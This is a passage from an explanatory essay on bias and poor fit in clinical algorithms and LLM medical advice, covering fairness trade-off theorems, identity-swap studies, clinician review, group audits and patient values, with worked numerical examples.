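Optum and its critics disagreed about which outcome the score should track. Even people who agree on the outcome can disagree about whether an algorithm is biased, because "unbiased" has several reasonable definitions and an algorithm usually can't meet all of them at once.

Take an algorithm that either flags a patient as having a disease or doesn't. A hospital might want a flag to mean the same thing in every group, so that the same share of flagged patients turn out to be sick. It might want the algorithm to catch the same share of sick patients in each group. Or it might want healthy patients in each group to face the same risk of a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects these three wishes with an identity (written here with the true-positive rate):

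FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Here p is the prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are sick. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of sick patients the algorithm flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of healthy patients it flags.

The identity follows from counting. The algorithm correctly flags a fraction p × TPR of the group. It makes (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags for every correct one, and dividing the fraction of the group falsely flagged by the healthy fraction, 1 − p, gives the FPR.

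Suppose an algorithm has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, and the disease is twice as common in group B as in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% |
| Sick patients | 100 | 200 |
| Sick patients flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 800 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 160 |
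| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

Flagged patients are equally likely to be sick in both groups (equal PPV), and the algorithm catches the same share of sick patients in each (equal TPR). But a healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, which can lead to worry and needless treatment. This gap arises without any mistake or prejudice in the model, because prevalence, PPV and TPR together determine the false positive rate (FPR).

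The hospital could require an FPR of 8.9% in both groups, but then the TPR or the PPV in group B would have to change. If the PPV stays at 50%, the TPR in group B falls to about 36%, and the algorithm misses almost two thirds of the sick patients in that group. If the TPR stays at 80%, the PPV in group B has to rise to about 69%. This would take a more accurate model, and a flagged patient would then be more likely to be sick in group B than in group A.

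Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labeled high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk label meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates.

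A risk score generally cannot meet three fairness conditions at once: it is calibrated within each group, the sick have the same average score in each group, and so do the healthy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence. Even coming close to meeting all three requires being close to one of those special cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so unbiased doctors estimating risks by hand would face the same limit.

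The theorem doesn't make every gap acceptable. An algorithm can be worse for one group on all of these measures, and a better model may improve several of them at once. But the theorem means a hospital has to decide which inequality matters most for a particular tool. For a sepsis alert, where a missed case can be fatal, it would probably put equal true positive rates first. If a flag leads to risky surgery, false positives deserve more weight. The recorded prevalence may also be too low for a group that doctors have underdiagnosed.

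Technical fixes for bias have drawbacks. Shah's team trained models to predict outcomes such as death in the hospital and readmission, then applied several methods for making them fairer. The methods brought the groups closer together on the chosen measure but made the predictions less reliable. Shah told Stanford HAI that "you might actually make the algorithm worse for everybody."

"Check the output for bias" is therefore an incomplete instruction. A doctor who notices many false alarms in group B and starts to dismiss flags for that group more readily will miss more of its sick patients.

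### LLM advice that changes with the patient's identity

An LLM has no single threshold or target to examine, but researchers can test it for bias by changing how the patient's identity is described and keeping the medical facts the same. If the advice changes by more than the LLM's answers vary at random, the identity must be the reason.

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest tests of this kind in *Nature Medicine*. They used 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. According to TechTarget, each case had 32 versions, 31 that described the patient's identity and one that didn't. Nine LLMs produced about 1.7 million outputs.

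The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than clinically indicated, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. They also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often told poorer patients that they needed no further tests. Some of this bias harms the group that gets more care, because an unneeded CT scan exposes patients to radiation.

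In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using 32 patient identities and an unlabeled control. Its decisions varied with identity at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o, and it seemed to do worse on several measures.

Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging about bias. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same four questions to OpenEvidence, an LLM tool that draws on the medical literature and is used daily by tens of thousands of US physicians. Across 100 cases and 20 identities, the tool's answers were consistent on triage, tests and treatment but diverged sharply on mental health screening. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases under 16 sets of conditions. The tool sent 52% of emergencies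 to less urgent care than they needed, but race and gender had no significant effect, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

The ChatGPT Health study had only 960 responses, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The two studies may also have found more consistency because triage has fairly explicit rules, while doctors have much more discretion over whether to suggest a mental health assessment. If so, outputs will tend to be most biased where reviewers have no clear standard for judging them.

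These tests all use written cases in which a label states the patient's identity. In a real chart, an LLM might respond less to a label buried among other facts, or it might respond to hints of identity such as the patient's insurance or address.

### Why one reviewer can rarely see bias

A doctor reviewing an LLM's draft can't see what the LLM would have advised if the patient had been straight or rich. Suppose a gay man comes in with stomach pain and the draft suggests a mental health assessment. The suggestion looks thorough, and the doctor may well approve it. She might approve six more for other gay patients that month, each defensible on its own, without noticing that the LLM hardly ever suggests it for her straight patients with stomach pain.

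In principle she could notice a pattern over time, but miss rates are very hard to compare from memory. Return to the sepsis score that misses 10% of sick men and 15% of sick women. A standard formula gives the number of sick patients needed in each group to detect the difference:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The two miss rates, a and b, are 0.10 and 0.15, and m is their average, 0.125. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a study of two groups with equal miss rates would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so a study would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. The study therefore needs about 686 sick men and 686 sick women.

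Suppose a hospital doctor treats 100 patients with sepsis a year, half of them women. In an average year the score would miss five of the men and seven or eight of the women, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. She would need almost 14 years to see 686 of each, and she would have to keep count of the misses. If the score missed 30% of women, three times the rate for men, she would still need about 62 of each, more than she treats in a year.

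She would also have to find out about the misses, but a false negative usually gives her nothing to review. A sepsis score that is too low doesn't set off an alert. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors received referrals only for patients above the 55th percentile, so they never considered a Black patient whom the algorithm wrongly placed at the 50th.

Showing the reviewer what the algorithm based its answer on might help. If an algorithm diagnoses pneumonia from a part of the image outside the lungs, a doctor who sees this should distrust the diagnosis. In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

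Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. They judged two patients without AI, six with an AI model's scores, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, The Hospitalist reports. Three of the six AI cases came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, and the clinicians did not know which was which.

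The researchers planted three biases, described in the trial's registration (reproduced by Syfrah), and each clinician saw only one. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. The filter is unrelated to any group of patients and is more like the metal token in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues.

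About half of the clinicians (226) also saw an explanation whenever the model scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100. This was a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The researchers meant the biased models' heatmaps to be obviously wrong. The heart failure model's heatmaps highlighted body fat, co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), and the pneumonia model's highlighted areas of low bone density.

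| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points. Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, the ability to rule out a disease that the patient doesn't have, as would be expected if clinicians accepted false diagnoses of pneumonia in older patients or heart failure in obese patients. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected people to notice the absurd heatmaps and stop relying on the model. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so some may have seen the misplaced colors without understanding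 what they meant.

The study was a web survey, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Clinicians with a real patient might be more careful, though they would also be busier. Three biased cases are too few for anyone to learn a model's pattern of errors, so the study shows how clinicians respond to biased outputs but is little evidence of whether they would spot the pattern after a year. It also tested false positives, and the patients whom Optum's algorithm ranked too low would have been even harder to notice.

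The AI could still improve accuracy on average. If the figures carried over to a hospital, a model without heatmaps would do so as long as fewer than about one case in five got a biased prediction, because at that rate the gain (2.9 × 0.8) roughly equals the loss (11.3 × 0.2). But a hospital that looked only at its average would miss that its patients over 80 were getting much worse diagnoses than before.

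### The reviewer's own prejudice

Human review could also make matters worse, since doctors have biases too. American doctors have undertreated Black patients' pain for decades. One study that Grote and Keeling cite found that clinicians held false beliefs about Black people, such as that their skin is thicker and their nerve endings less sensitive. Many algorithms get their bias from records of doctors' decisions, so it would be odd to treat doctors as a neutral check on them.

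The clearest evidence that overrides can widen a gap comes from outside medicine. Green and Chen (2019) recruited people online and gave them an algorithm's risk scores for criminal defendants. The participants often departed from the scores, tending to raise the risk for Black defendants and lower it for White ones. Green and Chen call this "disparate interaction". Even a tool that treated the two groups identically could therefore lead to unequal decisions. The participants were neither judges nor doctors. In 2022, Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in health care, but they think it plausible that the same thing happens when doctors grade knee pain.

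In the one medical case with good figures, the doctors in the care management program narrowed the racial gap only slightly. The share of Black patients they enrolled was 0.9 percentage points higher than race-blind selection would have produced. That result shows little sign of prejudice, but it also suggests that knowing their patients did little to help doctors find the sick people whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

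Whether a doctor's override narrows a gap between groups depends on whether the doctor or the model is more biased, as Crootof and colleagues noted. The network that predicts knee pain seems to be fairer to Black patients than the grade doctors normally use. A doctor who trusts the grade and overrules the network would restore the old gap, probably believing she was correcting the network's mistake. With Optum's cost model, a doctor who moved sicker patients up the list would have reduced the bias.

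Grote and Keeling argue that patients have a complaint about fairness only if the final decision is unfair, regardless of the algorithm's statistics. They would therefore allow an algorithm that works better for a disadvantaged group, if the decisions doctors make with its help are fair. I find no reason in the evidence above to assume those decisions will be fair, so someone has to measure whether they are.

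### How an audit by group finds what a reviewer cannot

An audit by group compares outputs with outcomes separately for each group. For the sepsis score, the hospital would list everyone who turned out to have sepsis, including patients for whom no alert went off, and compare how often the score missed men and women. It would also compare false-positive rates and check whether, among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% of each sex had sepsis.

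The study by Obermeyer and colleagues was an audit of this kind. It required the algorithm's scores, the patients' self-reported race, and health records that could be linked to both. No doctor in the program had all of this information available or could have compared almost 50,000 patients.

An audit can miss bias if it measures the algorithm against the wrong outcome. Optum's algorithm passed when measured against cost but failed when measured against illness. The bias checklist therefore includes the question of whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". A hospital needs no data to ask a vendor this question and can do so before buying anything. For a condition that doctors underdiagnose in women, the auditor needs a more reliable measure than the diagnoses in the chart, such as a blood test or scan that every patient in the sample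 gets.

Some checks need relatively few patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for finding biased targets. Its developers tested it on the cost example with a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and report that it picked out the less biased target.

Comparing miss rates still takes hundreds of sick patients per group, which is a serious obstacle for small groups. A hospital that sees 30 Native American patients with sepsis a year would need more than two decades to reach 686, so it would do better to pool its data with other hospitals. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect about one, even if the algorithm is perfectly fair.

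Auditors also have to choose among competing measures of bias. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely assessing whether a model in use will produce biased results. A hospital can at least choose its measure before it sees the figures, so that nobody picks the one that makes the tool look best.

LLMs are easier to audit in one respect, because the hospital can run its own identity swap. It can take a few hundred past cases, change only the description of the patient, and compare the drafts. Each case serves as its own control, so the auditor sees directly how the drafts differ, while the reviewing doctor sees only one version.

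If the hospital also records what reviewers do with the outputs, it can compare the algorithm's decisions with the final ones. Suppose the algorithm misses 15% of sick women and 10% of sick men, and after review the figures are 12% and 5%. Review would then have helped both groups but widened the gap between them from 5 percentage points to 7.

A reviewer may be able to correct for a bias once an audit has found it. Doctors in the US commonly use a formula, the pooled cohort equations, to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, and they consider statins when the risk reaches 7.5%. Shah told Stanford HAI that the formula is known to overestimate the risk for East Asians, and that clinicians often use a different cutoff for these patients. They can make this correction for each patient because others have already compared the formula's predictions with the outcomes of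 many people.

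## Poor fit: outputs that suit most patients but not this one

When people say that a doctor knows the patient and a computer doesn't, they usually mean poor fit. The algorithm's output is wrong for this patient because of some fact or value it doesn't reflect. The same output would be good advice for another patient with an identical chart, so it would be odd to call it an error.

Poor fit has three causes. The algorithm may lack a fact about the patient, the patient may be unlike the people whose records it was trained on, or the algorithm may be designed around a goal (usually living as long as possible) that the patient doesn't share. An insurer's prediction of how long someone will need nursing care and a surgeon's risk score can both go wrong in any of these ways.

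### A risk score that assumes a blood transfusion

In the transfusion example from Crootof and colleagues, the algorithm doesn't account for the patient being a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse blood. Some invented numbers show how much that can matter. Suppose 10% of patients who have a certain operation need blood. Of those, 5% die if they receive it and 40% die if they don't. Other causes add 1.5 percentage points to the death rate for all patients who have the operation.

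Risk with transfusion: 1.5% + (10% × 5%) = 2.0%

Risk without transfusion: 1.5% + (10% × 40%) = 5.5%

The score gives every patient a risk of 2.0%, including the one whose risk is 5.5%. If leaving the disease untreated carries a 4% risk of death, the operation is safer than no treatment for most patients but more dangerous for her. The surgeon may not have to cancel it. If treating her anemia beforehand halved her chance of needing blood, her risk would fall to 1.5% + (5% × 40%), or 3.5%, and the operation would again be safer.

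The hospital is unlikely to find this problem in its statistics. If one patient in 200 refuses blood, the overall death rate is 2.02% instead of 2.00%, so the score still looks well calibrated. But in a clinic that has no blood to give, the risk is 5.5% for every patient, and comparing predicted with actual deaths would probably reveal the problem within a few hundred operations.

The patient refuses blood because of her religious values, but her refusal also changes her chance of dying, so it is a fact missing from the score. Values cause a separate problem when all the probabilities are right but the recommendation still isn't what the patient would choose.

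An algorithm can fail on patients unlike those it learned from. Children, for example, have growth plates, bands of cartilage near the ends of their bones, which adults lack. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, note that classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children's wrists and call healthy ones abnormal. A radiologist can see at a glance that a wrist belongs to a child. She is much less likely to know that the software learned from hardly any patients with a certain rare bone disease, because an X-ray doesn't show what data the software was trained on.

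### How a calibrated score can hide two kinds of patient

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a complication, and 100 of them go on to have it (the numbers are again invented). The model is calibrated, but the patients may still differ in some way it has no data on, such as whether they have anyone at home to help them.

| | Patients | True risk | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
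| Help at home | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| No help at home | 200 | 42% | 84 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

None of these patients has a 10% risk. If the hospital offers a nurse's visit to everyone who scores above 15%, nobody gets one, although 200 people have an actual risk far above that. An audit by group may not help either. If men and women are equally likely to lack help at home, the score is calibrated for both, and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

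The best argument for human review of poor fit is that a reviewer could sort these patients correctly by asking one question, though this depends on the reviewer asking it.

### The reference class problem

The developer could add help at home to the model, but the 200 high-risk patients may still differ in risk. Everyone belongs to many groups, and each group suggests a different risk. A woman might be over 70 (12% of whom have complications, say), a daily swimmer (3%) and diabetic (20%), and it is unclear which rate applies to her. The hospital may have treated only four diabetic swimmers over 70, too few to give a reliable rate for the combination.

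Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses it to argue against the popular idea that a score calibrated within two groups means the same thing for any individual in either group. Each individual also belongs to other groups, in which the score may be poorly calibrated. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. An imperfect predictor won't be calibrated for the group made up of just the people it got wrong.

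*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't a problem, because one can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the sets of interest. That is sensible advice for a hospital buying a risk score that knows which groups it cares about, but it doesn't help the surgeon treating the Jehovah's Witness unless somebody has collected data on enough patients who refused blood.

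The choice of model can matter a great deal for one patient even when it hardly matters on average. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured this with models that estimate whether an ovarian tumor is malignant from six facts, such as the patient's age and the size of the tumor. The researchers varied the type of model, the handling of measurements and missing data, and the hospital that supplied the training patients (in Leuven, Rome or Malmö), which gave 594 combinations. They trained a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples, then had all 59,400 models assess the same 100 patients.

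The models did well overall, with an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But even with 10,000 patients in each training sample, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. For one patient they spanned 99 points. With a 10% threshold for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to recommend it.

More data would not solve this. When Barreñada and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and varied only the random sample, the spread fell from 22 points with 400 training patients to 4 points with 10,000. The rest of the spread came from choices about the model and the data. (The large training samples were synthetic, and 37% of the tumors were malignant, which makes for a wider spread than a rare disease would.)

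A doctor normally sees one model's estimate. If it is 8%, she can't know whether an equally accurate model would have given the same patient 30%. Barreñada and colleagues still support using the models, because they can improve decisions across many patients. They conclude that the estimate always describes a group, and that the decision becomes personal only when the doctor and patient discuss it.

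### Meehl's broken leg

Psychologists and doctors were already arguing in the 1940s and 1950s about how far a prediction for a group applies to one of its members. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes both sides. The psychologist Gordon Allport denied that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport said that he either will or won't, and that someone who knew all the causes could predict which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill thought this sort of objection foolish in medicine, because if every patient is unique, a doctor can't learn from past patients either.

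The psychologist Paul Meehl held a view closer to Hill's, but in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) he described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows this should put the chance that he will go near zero. The table can't account for the broken leg because it contains only his past Fridays.

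Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice facts about a patient that a statistical formula misses, but he wanted someone to track how often they were right. Once a clinician's guess is definite enough to write down, Meehl wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially." He also warned against seeing too many patients as exceptions to the formula.

To see why, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 outputs really are a poor fit and that a doctor spots 16 of them. If she also sees special circumstances in one in ten of the other 980, she will make 98 mistaken overrides. About six in seven of her overrides would then be wrong, and she might well remember only the 16. This could still be worth it if a missed broken leg is fatal and a needless override costs little. (Whether overrides help on balance is a question for the trials.)

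Recht explains why a clinician can't expect to beat a good formula without information that the formula doesn't use. If Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of the Fridays that look the same on paper, someone who always predicts that he'll go is right 90% of the time. Someone who goes by hunches, and predicts that he'll stay home on a tenth of those Fridays chosen more or less at random, is right (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 82% of the time. Recht calls this a rigged game, because once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success, the formula is bound to do well.

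A reason for overriding the score has to be a plain fact with an obvious and very large effect, such as a broken leg or a patient's refusal of blood. A doctor's sense that a patient "looks frail" is vaguer, and the score may already reflect her frailty through her age and blood tests. If it does, a doctor who raises the risk estimate further is counting her frailty twice.

Algorithms can use more facts about a patient now than they could in 1954. Recht notes that LLMs can process detailed health records, so more and more information is machine-readable. An LLM might find a patient's refusal of blood in a chaplain's old note that a busy surgeon would never open, but it would miss a refusal that nobody wrote down.

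### Treatment rankings and the patient's goals

IBM's Watson for Oncology used a cancer patient's record to sort treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by outcome statistics such as disease-free survival. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that such a system threatens shared decision-making, in which the doctor and patient choose together, because the patient's values don't drive the ranking. For example, some patients with terminal cancer want to live as long as possible, while others would accept a shorter life to avoid more chemotherapy.

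Suppose treatment A gives a patient 24 months to live, 8 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives her 20 months, 1 of them with severe side effects. A ranking by survival puts A first. Let w be the value she places on a month with severe side effects, where a month without them counts as 1. Then A is worth 16 + 8w and B is worth 19 + w, so B is better for her if w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If she values a month with severe side effects at a third of a month without them, the ranking is wrong for her, even though every figure in it is correct.

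McDougall thinks it is too late for the doctor to raise the patient's goals during human review, once the list is on the screen, because the patient is then reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's values. She also worries that doctors and patients will treat the list as the right answer without noticing that it contains a value judgment. She proposes "value-flexible" AI, which takes in the individual patient's goals before it ranks anything.

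In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci thinks McDougall overstates the threat. He argues that machine learning could take account of many different patients' values, and is better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. He also says that Watson only advises, and that the doctor and patient still decide. Doctors could always sway patients by how they presented the options, so the worry isn't new. He ends by worrying that adding the patient's point of view to the calculation might make the advice opaque and "not purely medical".

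McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answers that she sees opportunities in these systems as well as risks. The two are therefore closer than Di Nucci's reply suggests, but they disagree about where the patient's values belong. Di Nucci is right that advice isn't a decision, but a list sorted by survival goes beyond reporting evidence. His concern about opacity seems to depend on the system's design. If the system showed the months and side effects for each treatment, and let the patient change w and watch the order change, anyone could see which part was medicine and which was preference. If it adjusted the order silently, the doctor couldn't tell why B had come first.

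The early tests of Watson couldn't have detected this kind of poor fit, because they measured how often it agreed with doctors, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show whether patients wanted what the doctors chose. In an Indian study with IBM funding, Watson agreed with doctors in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, point out that the researchers counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice was in either the green or the amber group.

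Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest borrowing a measure called value-congruence from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. Value-congruence is roughly how well the choice matches what the patient says matters to them. A hospital could use it to compare patients who decided with and without the software.

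### How well clinicians know the patient

Human review can correct poor fit only if the reviewer knows, or finds out, what makes the patient different. Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois Chicago, has studied how often doctors find this out. In UIC's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, he gives the example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control. The doctor raises the dose, which is the standard treatment. But the patient has lost their health insurance and can't afford the drug, or can no longer understand how to take it. Weiner calls the doctor's mistake a contextual error.

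In a 2010 study, Weiner and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 111 internal medicine physicians at 14 US practices. The doctors didn't know which visits were fake. Each actor dropped two hints, one about a possible medical complication and one about something in the patient's life, such as money, transport or caring for a relative. If the doctor followed up a hint, the actor gave a scripted answer. The answer changed what the doctor should do in only some versions of the visit.

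The doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life. The next table shows how often they made an error-free plan.

| What the hints pointed to | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing that mattered | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A decisive fact about the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

The 22% counts against the claim that clinicians know their patients, but more than a quarter of the plans had errors even when the hints didn't point to a real problem. The drop in error-free plans from 73% to 22% is therefore a better guide to the effect of the patient's circumstances. These figures aren't the error rates of ordinary practice, because the study used only four scenarios and every visit gave the doctor a chance to make a mistake.

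The actors were also strangers to the doctors. A family doctor who has seen someone for ten years may already know that they lost their job. But people who have just met the patient do much of the review in hospitals, and a radiologist may never meet the patient. The doctors in Weiner's study were also making their own plans, and nobody tested whether they would have asked more or fewer questions if they had been given a finished plan.

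Doctors may not realize how much they miss. *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study of medical specialists in the Netherlands, found that the specialists broadly agreed that a patient's circumstances matter but struggled to consider them systematically. They described more cases where they had adapted care to the patient than where they had failed to. The researchers think this is probably because a missed circumstance is hard to recognize in hindsight. For example, if a diabetic patient with insurance problems doesn't come back, the doctor may never learn about those problems.

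### How LLMs handle a patient's circumstances

Researchers don't seem to have given LLMs the same test as Weiner's doctors, but some recent studies are fairly similar. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven LLMs as assistants to patients caring for a wound. When the models had only the conversation, they made errors in 68% of their answers on average. The figure fell to 63% when they also had the steps of the procedure, and to 55% when they had a handout on care after surgery as well.

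The models often assumed facts about the patient that nobody had established. They confirmed objects they couldn't see ("Yes, that is tape") or told the patient to go on to the next step when it wasn't clear that the patient had finished the current one. Giving the models the procedure seemed to make the second problem more common, according to an LLM that graded the answers. The procedure describes what patients in general should do next, but the models apparently treated it as evidence of what this patient had already done. At least one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old, so current models may well do better.

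Newer models still have trouble with individual patients. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) judged ten LLMs against rubrics written for particular cancer patients. By one of the paper's two measures of violations, GPT-5.6-Luna had violations in 3% of treatment cases but 42% of follow-up cases. No model got below 35% in follow-up. The rubrics don't measure fit alone, but a hospital that checked only the treatment advice would have greatly overestimated that model.

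LLMs change their answers when given more information about a patient, sometimes for the worse. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini refined their diagnoses appropriately when the added information was strong evidence, such as changes in a heart tracing or bleeding in the gut. In other cases, the added information led to clinically worrying changes.

It's hard to say in general how much an LLM should respond to a patient's circumstances. Suggesting an equally effective, cheaper drug to someone who has lost their insurance fits the advice to the patient. But if the LLM leaves out a scan that it would have recommended for a richer person with the same symptoms, it shows the bias that Omar and colleagues found. Both the LLM and the person reviewing it therefore have to use the same fact in one decision and disregard it in another.

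### The case against too much tailoring

If a reviewer tailors every output, the hospital loses the fairness of treating like cases alike. Crootof and colleagues point out that it also loses the efficiency of a general recommendation and, when the reviewer is mistaken, the accuracy of a good algorithm.

The loss of fairness is easy to overlook because each exception can seem humane. Suppose two patients with the same score are waiting for the same operation. One is a retired lawyer who explains that he needs to be well for his daughter's wedding, and the surgeon moves him up the list. The other has a similar reason but doesn't think to mention it. If this happens often, patients who are good at talking to doctors will get better care.

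A rule can't anticipate every case. Crootof and colleagues compare the problem to criminal sentencing, where guidelines save time but leave out some mitigating factors, so judges sometimes adjust the result. Some people believe only a human can decide what is fair in these unusual cases.

Part of this conflict goes away if the reviewer has to name the fact behind an override and would do the same for any other patient with that fact. Using 5.5% for every patient who refuses blood still treats like cases alike, because refusing blood is a relevant difference between cases. If reviewers record their reasons, the hospital can also check, as Meehl wanted, whether patients with a given exception had different outcomes.

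Values are harder to handle this way. Two patients with the same cancer may rightly get different treatments because they want different things, and there may be no outcome that shows which doctor was right. The hospital can at least check that the doctors asked both patients what they wanted.

### Flagging unusual patients and asking for missing facts

Software could help spot poor fit. Toma and Yusupov propose a second algorithm that compares each patient with the training population and warns the doctor about unusual features or rare combinations of them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends detecting such patients and having the model give no answer, leaving the case to a clinician. These are proposals, and it remains to be shown that patients do better when doctors get the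 warnings.

Barreñada and colleagues mention a simple version, in which a model abstains unless its estimate rests on an effective sample of at least ten patients, or roughly as much information as ten patients just like this one would provide. Ten is a low threshold, because if two out of ten similar patients had cancer, the 95% confidence interval for the risk would run from about 3% to 56%.

The ovarian tumor results also suggest that this kind of rule would miss a lot, because it detects only the uncertainty that comes from having too few patients. That uncertainty was a small part of the spread when the training samples were large, so a patient could pass the check easily and still get very different risk estimates from two good models. Barreñada and colleagues acknowledge that the rule leaves out some sources of uncertainty and consider it a start.

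According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, prediction models usually give the doctor a single risk estimate with no range around it. The article argues that developers should report the uncertainty, but cautions that explaining it to patients is difficult and not always a good idea.

An out-of-range flag would not help the Jehovah's Witness, because her age, heart and blood tests may all be ordinary, with nothing to show that the score doesn't apply to her. The software would need to ask whether she accepts transfusions before giving a number. With her answer, it could replace 2.0% with 5.5%.

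Showing that information is missing seems to help, as with the "unknown" entries for allergies in the CREOLA notes. But a developer can only include questions that someone has thought of, and a form covering everything in a patient's life would be too long for anyone to complete properly. The doctor also has to use the answers. In Weiner's study, doctors usually had to follow up a hint to make an error-free plan, but those who asked the right question sometimes still made the wrong plan.

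## Unkindness: outputs that hurt or demean the patient

An output is unkind if it, or the way it reaches the patient, needlessly hurts, blames, frightens or demeans them. Even an output that is accurate, fair and well suited to the patient can be unkind. Some distress is unavoidable, since a cancer diagnosis will frighten almost anyone and hiding it to spare the patient would be worse.

Suppose a man's tests show that drinking has scarred his liver. An LLM drafts a portal message calling him an alcoholic and saying that his alcohol abuse has caused cirrhosis. The message arrives on a Friday evening, and he reads it alone, with nobody to call until Monday. On Monday he learns that a risk score has put him near the bottom of the waiting list for a specialist clinic.

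Although all of this may be medically correct, the words label him, the timing leaves him alone with the news, and some people would say that a machine should not have decided his place on the list. Better wording would not fix the timing, and fixing both would not resolve the objection to the machine's role.

### Words that label or blame

Guidelines on addiction discourage words like "alcoholic" and "addict" because they define people by their illness. They recommend person-first language, such as "person with a substance use disorder". Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, tested whether LLMs follow this advice. They gave 14 LLMs 60 prompts about alcohol use, alcohol-related liver disease and drug use, and physicians checked the answers against guidelines from two US national institutes.

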